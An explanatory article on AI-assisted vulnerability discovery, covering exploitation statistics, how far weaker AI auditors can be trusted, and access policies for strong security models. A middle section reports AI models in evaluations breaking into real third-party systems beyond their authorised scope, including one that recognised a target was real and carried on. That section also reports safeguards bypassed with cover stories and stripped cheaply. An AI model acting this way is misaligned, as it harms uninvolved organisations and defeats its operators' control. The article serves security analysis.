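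VulnCheck counted 768 flaws first reported as exploited in 2024 and 884 in 2025. That 15% increase was smaller than the growth in newly catalogued flaws (CVEs), which rose by about 20%, from roughly 40,000 to 48,000. A mid-2026 forecast also found that the number of flaws needing urgent action had not grown with the total.

VulnCheck's count of 884 equals almost 2% of the CVEs published that year, about eight times Google's share. VulnCheck's share is higher partly because it includes older flaws that attackers first used in 2025. It also collects reports from many sources, while Google counts what it saw itself.

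It makes sense that exploitation grows more slowly than discovery. A criminal group that already has three reliable ways into company networks gains little from a fourth. It still has to find victims, move through their networks and collect the ransom, and knowing more flaws doesn't help with any of that. Many of the newly discovered flaws are also ones no attacker would bother with, like those in odd combinations of curl options.

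These counts include only exploitation that somebody noticed. If a spy uses a zero-day against five chosen targets, the attack may not appear in anyone's figures for years. The private exploits in RAND's collection lasted almost seven years on average before their flaws became public. If AI has so far helped spies more than criminals, that would take a long time to appear in the published figures. The figures are better evidence about mass attacks, which are hard to hide.

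### How quickly do attackers strike?

Time to exploitation usually means the time between the publication of a flaw or its patch and the first known attack. Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, put the average at 63 days for 2018–19 and only five days for 2023. People often quote such figures as proof that defenders have almost no time left. They are less solid than they look, because the answer depends on when the clock starts and stops. PHP2Shell alone could supply any of these:

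| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time to exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Calif finds the flaws | First known attempt | 77 days |
| PHP releases the fix | First known attempt | −4 days |
| PHP releases the fix | First confirmed success becomes public | 6 days |

A single large negative number can greatly lower an average. If attackers use one zero-day for a year before the patch, it counts as −365 days and cancels out 36 flaws that were each exploited ten days after the patch. The average is then about zero, even though companies had ten days to install the patch for 36 of the 37 flaws.

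Attackers in recent years also look faster than they are. Suppose attackers exploit half of a year's flaws after ten days and the other half after 400. The true average is 205 days, but a researcher who calculates it six months later has seen only the first half and will report ten days. The average for any recent year should therefore rise as slower attacks occur.

Averages also leave out flaws that nobody exploits, which are nearly all of them. If a company has a thousand flaws to patch, attackers will probably use only a handful, and the company's main difficulty is that it can't be sure which ones. A company that reads "five days" may instead conclude that it has five days to install each patch.

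Extreme values distort the averages, but not the share of flaws exploited on or before the day the CVE appeared. VulnCheck found that this share was 23.6% for its 2024 flaws and about 29% for its 2025 flaws. Early attacks therefore seem to be getting more common, though much less dramatically than the averages suggest. In most known cases, the first attack still came after publication, when a quick defender could already have acted. In the PHP case, a company that patched on 21 October was almost a week ahead of the first confirmed successful attack, but four days too late to stop the attack on Amazon's decoy, if that exploit worked.

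## Do defenders need AI auditors, and how far can they rely on them?

The arms-race scenario ends with the claim that defenders must check their code with AI at least as strong as the attackers' AI. Written out, the argument is:

1. Attackers can search any code with a model of a certain strength.
2. Code that people have secured contains flaws that such a model finds.
3. No cheaper method removes those flaws.
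4. So defenders must search their code with a model at least as strong.

The conclusion follows from the first three steps only if a weaker auditor would miss flaws that the attacker's model finds. Otherwise, defenders need an AI auditor, but not one as strong as the attacker's model.

### Are the premises true?

The first premise was doubtful in April 2026, when Anthropic let only selected organisations use Mythos Preview. It is much more plausible now because anyone can download and run open-weight models. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) collects the figures. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.3 model at the end of August. On ExploitBench, the model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers got past its safeguards 64% of the time just by giving it a cover story, and a team that had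 never tried to remove a model's safeguards before removed them entirely for about $4,400 of computing.

"Any code" is still too strong. Attackers can download open-source programs and buy commercial ones, but they can usually only probe a bank's internal software from outside.

The second premise is true of curl, wolfSSL, FFmpeg, Postfix and OpenBSD, so it is probably true of nearly all software written with less care. But attackers often get in with stolen or weak passwords instead.

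Whether the third premise holds depends on the software. Memory-safe languages and machine-checked proofs can rule out whole classes of flaw, and turning off an unused feature costs almost nothing. For large existing programs, though, an AI audit is probably the cheapest option. Crosley describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute had a leading model attack a copy of the institute's own research platform. The model found a five-step attack for under £150.

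The premises therefore support using an AI auditor for most software already in use. Whether the auditor has to match the attacker's model is a separate question.

### Can a weaker model do the job?

The big advantage of a weaker model is its price. According to Crosley, an attempt at the AI Security Institute's simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. A defender could run DeepSeek about 71 times for the cost of one Opus run.

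Suppose that searching code also cost $85 per run with the stronger model and $1.19 with the weaker one, and that the stronger model found a certain flaw in one run out of 50 and the weaker model in one out of 1,000. Finding the flaw would cost about $4,250 on average with the stronger model but only $1,190 with the weaker one, so repeated runs would more than make up for the weaker model's lower ability. But if the weaker model could never find the flaw, no amount of spending on more runs would help.

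antirez, the pen name of Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database program Redis, thinks the hardest flaws are of this second kind. His example is the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which nobody can recognise without connecting the missing check, the wrap-around arithmetic and the unsafe step. Repeated runs of one model take different paths through the code, but eventually they stop producing new ideas. After that, he argues, the limit is the model's intelligence and not the number of runs.

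He tried weaker models on the OpenBSD code. Some flagged the missing check, but they also flagged many things that only resembled familiar mistakes, and they couldn't explain how this one would cause a crash. The experiment was informal, and "never" is a strong claim about a system whose output is partly random. Still, results from the simulated network give some support to the idea of a ceiling. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, while the best models kept making progress as the institute gave them more tokens.

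The Arizona State team succeeded with older GPT models and a better workflow, which suggests the opposite, but both findings make sense if most flaws are ordinary and a few are very hard to find. Anthropic similarly says that publicly available models can find many flaws but not the most sophisticated ones.

Defenders can also tell their auditor things an attacker has to guess. A shop can tell it that each voucher should work only once, and a weaker model given this rule may spot a violation that a stronger model without it would take for normal behaviour. Having the source code also gives defenders an advantage over attackers, though a smaller one than it used to, and none if the software is open source.

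A weaker AI auditor is far better than none, and probably lets defenders remove most of the flaws an ordinary criminal would find. But it is a poor substitute for a stronger one when a spy agency with the best available model might spend months on a single program.

### Does security go to the highest bidder?

Breunig (2026) argued in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that if using more tokens keeps producing more progress, defenders must spend more on finding exploits than attackers will. He compared this to cryptocurrencies that rely on "proof of work", in which computers compete to solve a pointless puzzle and the one that does the most computing is most likely to win.

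Breunig put the cost of one attempt by Mythos Preview at $12,500. That was too high, because he priced all 100 million tokens as text the model writes, which cost five times as much as text it reads. Crosley estimates a few hundred dollars. Breunig's argument doesn't depend on the figure, because any fall in token prices applies to both sides, and an attacker will still be willing to spend up to the value of the exploit.

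Whether a defender has to outspend the attacker depends on how much their searches overlap. If everyone finds flaws in the same order, from easiest to hardest, Breunig's rule is exactly right, because a defender who searches first and spends a little more than any attacker will have found everything the attacker finds.

If the two sides find flaws independently, as in Anderson's model of Paddy and Brian, the share of the attacker's discoveries that the defender has already fixed depends only on how much the defender has searched. Comparing the two sides' budgets can therefore give the wrong answer. A defender who spends twice as much as the attacker, but has done only a fiftieth of the searching needed on average to find a given flaw, has fixed only 2% of what the attacker finds. A defender who has done five times that average amount has fixed 99.3%, even if the attacker spends twice as much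 as the defender.

Real searches lie somewhere in between, since people using similar models find many of the same flaws. Enough computing will eventually solve the cryptocurrency puzzle, but antirez argues that no amount will let a weak model find certain flaws. If he is right, the proof-of-work comparison also fails for this reason. He concludes that better models, and earlier access to them, will decide the outcome.

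Breunig's argument about open source is stronger. If a thousand companies use a library and each pays $1,000 towards checking it, the library gets a million-dollar audit that few of them could afford alone. But a popular library also attracts attackers with larger budgets, as he admits, and it gets the audit only if the companies pay.

### What is a clean report worth?

An auditor can report a flaw that isn't there or miss one that is. Nearly all the published figures measure the first kind of mistake.

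Reviewers checked 1,752 of Mythos Preview's findings. Of these, 90.6% were real and 62.4% kept their severity rating. These rates help a maintainer decide whether to read a report, but they don't measure how many flaws the model missed, because the reviewers looked only at what it had reported. The true-positive rate would be 90.6% whether the code contained 2,000 serious flaws, most of which the model found, or 50,000, almost all of which it missed.

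The miss rate matters most when an auditor finds nothing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a program has a serious flaw, and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. The chance that the program has a flaw after a clean report is then:

| Auditor's chance of missing the flaw | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 20% | 17% |
| 60% | 38% |
| 90% | 47% |

In the last case the owner has learned almost nothing.

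The best measured miss rate comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, where seven systems together missed nine of 63 planted flaws, or 14%. A single system would have missed more, and genuine flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Scores also vary widely between tests. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* lists best results of 12.9% and 77.8% on two tests of flaw detection as of early 2026.

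For real software, later searches give a rough idea of what earlier ones missed. Mythos Preview's search of curl in May led to one confirmed vulnerability, and curl's next release fixed 18. If even half of those were already in the code, the search found roughly one in ten. Mozilla fixed 22 Firefox flaws after its work with Opus 4.6 and another 271 after its work with Mythos Preview. If all of these were there from the start, the first search found under 8% of them. That search was also much smaller, so the figure doesn't fairly measure Opus 4.6. But an owner relying on a clean report is just as exposed to missed flaws whether the cause is a weaker model or a smaller search.

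Antirez points out that weak models report flaws everywhere and sometimes hit on a real one by luck. A better model raises fewer false alarms, so if it still can't understand the OpenBSD flaw, it is more likely to report that the code is fine. A better auditor can therefore produce a cleaner report on code that is no safer. Code written to deceive an auditor can also mislead it.

Companies that sell audits could measure their miss rates by running the AI auditor on a year-old version of a program and counting how many of the flaws found since then it misses. The model must have finished training before those flaws became public, or it may reproduce them from its training data. The test would still leave out flaws that nobody has found yet, but customers would learn far more from it than from a true-positive rate.

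### When one model writes and checks the code

Many programmers now have one AI system write code and another review it. If both are copies of the same model, they may overlook the same flaws.

Suppose a model leaves 100 flaws in a large program, and an independent reviewer would catch 80 of them. Suppose also that half of the flaws come from mistaken assumptions, such as how another library treats an unusual address. A second copy of the model makes the same assumptions, so it may approve all 50 of those flaws. If it catches 80% of the rest, 60 flaws remain instead of the 20 an independent reviewer would leave. A second copy is therefore much more useful for catching oversights than misunderstandings.

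People working independently can also make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of the same program, then ran every version on a million test inputs. On more than 1,200 of the inputs, at least two versions failed together, far more often than if the versions had failed independently. Different people found the same parts of the problem difficult. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public code, so using two of them probably helps less than one might hope.

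Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how much a shared model weakens a security review. The weakness may matter less against an attacker who uses the same model, because that attacker will have the same blind spots. The danger comes from an attacker with a different or later model. Tools that aren't language models, such as memory checkers, fuzzers and proof checkers, are a better second check because they fail for different reasons.

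### Who checks the auditor?

Someone with enough expertise still has to judge an AI auditor's reports. In the AI Security Institute's test on its own platform, the whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens, but the institute needed its most experienced engineers to pick out the important reports on the source code.

Those engineers presumably learned by reading a lot of code, including easy cases that an AI system would now handle. If junior staff never do that work, a company may have nobody able to replace its experts in ten years. Staff who can still find flaws may also stop looking carefully once they expect the AI system to find them.

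There is little direct evidence from security that relying on AI weakens people's own skills, but there is some from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found growths 28% of the time before it was introduced and 22% of the time afterwards. The study didn't assign patients at random, so other changes may have contributed to the fall. Code review is also a different skill, and an AI system that explains its findings might teach a junior programmer more than a busy colleague would.

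A company can keep its code reviewers in practice fairly cheaply by having them review some code before they see the AI's report. Comparing their findings with the AI's would also show what each misses.

### When the auditor does the damage

A model that can prove a flaw is real can usually exploit it, and may do so somewhere its operator did not intend. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations that were not part of the tests.

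Anthropic started reviewing its own tests in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. In each test, Claude had to find a secret on another machine in a simulated network. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the tests.

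- **Opus 4.7** was supposed to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, took passwords and reached a database. Its written reasoning recognised each time that the system was real, and it carried on.
- **Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped software package on a public site that many programmers use. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installed packages to check them for malicious code. Claude used passwords from the scanner to get further into that company's systems.
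- **An unreleased research model** couldn't reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

None of this took great skill. The models used weak passwords, pages that didn't ask for a password and other well-known weaknesses. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed.

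Mythos 5 nearly avoided the problem. Early in its reasoning, it wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the date was in 2026. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company also blamed motivated reasoning and the models' willingness to cause harm in order to complete a narrow task.

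Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that isn't a good estimate of the risk from an auditor because most of the runs gave the model no particular reason to look outside. When the AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in one of its own tests, they took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of 122 runs, according to Crosley. An auditor that reads source code in a sealed container has less opportunity and less reason to do this than one told to break into a network.

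Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what happened. This only partly reassures defenders, because the safeguards also block some legitimate security work. Partners who use Mythos 5 for defence get it without those safeguards, so the strongest auditors most need outside controls.

Anthropic now asks testing partners to seal the environment, check before each test that it is sealed, and have a monitor that can stop a run. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if someone has left a connection open. If a model is told "You do not have internet access" and then finds a connection, it may infer that everything it can reach is part of the exercise. The same rules would suit any company that runs a powerful auditor near its live systems.

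### A break-in through a supplier

In October 2026 Cathedral, a months-old security start-up founded by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was acting under a programme that invites outsiders to test Anthropic's security.

Anthropic was about as well equipped as a defender can be. It had Mythos-class models, and since April it had put security ahead of other work, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Cathedral's agents got in through business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies.

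The two sides agree on the route but little else. In its draft report, Cathedral says the agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Cathedral calls this a wake-up call for American companies because weaknesses in ordinary office software were enough to endanger one of the most advanced organisations.

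Anthropic says Cathedral reached only a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic account records but no customer conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic also says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replies that it minimised its access to data.

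Cathedral and Anthropic both have something to gain from their version, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The most useful outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, who read the report at the Washington Post's request. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's story, reports that he considered the problems significant. He thought that every company struggles with outside software that connects to its systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

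*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Cathedral told the Post its agents first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If that is true, the case is mild evidence that Anthropic's own defences worked, and the "12 hours" doesn't include the failed attempts. It is stronger evidence that auditing your own code doesn't protect you from flaws in somebody else's. Anthropic switched off the affected products until the suppliers had fixed them, but it probably couldn't have read the suppliers' source code beforehand.

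A customer in this position can ask suppliers for proof of an audit and can limit what each product can access. Limiting access is more dependable, because a sales tool that can't open the company's internal messages won't expose them, whether or not its maker checked it for flaws.

### Who gets the strongest auditors?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted to give defenders a head start. In May, it said that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model.

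Access widened in October, when Anthropic introduced three levels for security professionals who pass its checks. Every level includes Mythos 5.1, and the original partners moved to Specialized Access. The price has also fallen, from $25 to $10 per million tokens read and from $125 to $50 per million written. OpenAI runs an equivalent programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which relaxes the limits on security work for verified users. It also has specialised security models, and MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* groups one of them, GPT 5.5 Cyber, with Mythos.

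In July 2026 the US government set up Gold Eagle, a clearing house that coordinates finding and fixing flaws, according to WeLiveSecurity. This could spare maintainers duplicate reports. But a central collection of unpatched flaws would be very valuable to a thief, and a government that also conducts cyber operations may be tempted to exploit some of them itself.

Defenders without approval can use open-weight models, which are not far behind. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the AI Security Institute's finding that these models trail by four to seven months on security tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap is larger for long attacks. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, TechInformed reports. It was also much worse at the last stage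 of building an exploit. It never ran code of its own choosing on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20, according to NIST.

Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, worries most about organisations, such as a small-town electric co-op, that run software nobody has time to patch. He doubts that better security at the largest companies will help them. He is probably right, but giving the co-op a stronger model wouldn't solve its problem, because it doesn't write the software it uses and has nobody to read the model's reports. It would gain more if its suppliers had strong AI auditors and someone installed the updates for it.

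Access matters more to people who could start using a strong model right away, including independent researchers, smaller software companies, and defenders in countries that American companies won't serve. Some volunteer projects can get free scans. The rest can still use public models, which leaves them exposed mainly to the flaws that are hardest to find.

### Should companies restrict their strongest models?

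The case for restriction is that it gives defenders time. By late May, Anthropic's partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software, and no comparable model was yet publicly available to download. Developers can also loosen restrictions later, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. According to The Decoder, the AI Security Institute calls the growing abilities of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". If getting a capable model takes forged documents and several weeks, even a determined criminal may prefer an easier crime.

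*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues against relying on restricted access to models. Access controls stop working once an open model catches up. Even closed models can leak, and other developers can build their own versions. Nobody can update the safeguards on copies that people have already downloaded. The paper proposes that defenders develop attacking agents themselves, keep them inside audited test networks, and use what they learn to train agents that only defend. The July 2026 incidents are a problem for this plan because they happened in test networks that people believed were sealed.

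Export restrictions can also hinder security researchers, while criminals have no reason to apply for a licence. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between governments on exports of weapons and related technology, began to cover software for breaking into computers. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* recounts how this got in the way of researchers who shared flaws across borders or took part in international bug bounties. After they and several large companies protested, the US declined to apply the rule as written, and governments narrowed it.

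Defenders' head start is very valuable for software that gets patched within weeks, but it makes little difference for software that takes years to patch. Less than five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. That is long enough to search a great deal of code, but maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them by November.

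This suggests restricting a model only while it can do something that freely available models can't. Once an open model can build the same exploits, the restriction no longer keeps that ability from attackers, but it still keeps a useful auditor from defenders who haven't been approved. Developers would have to keep testing open models and relax their own rules as those models improve. They would also have to accept that some criminals who could have managed without the newly released model will use it because it is more convenient.
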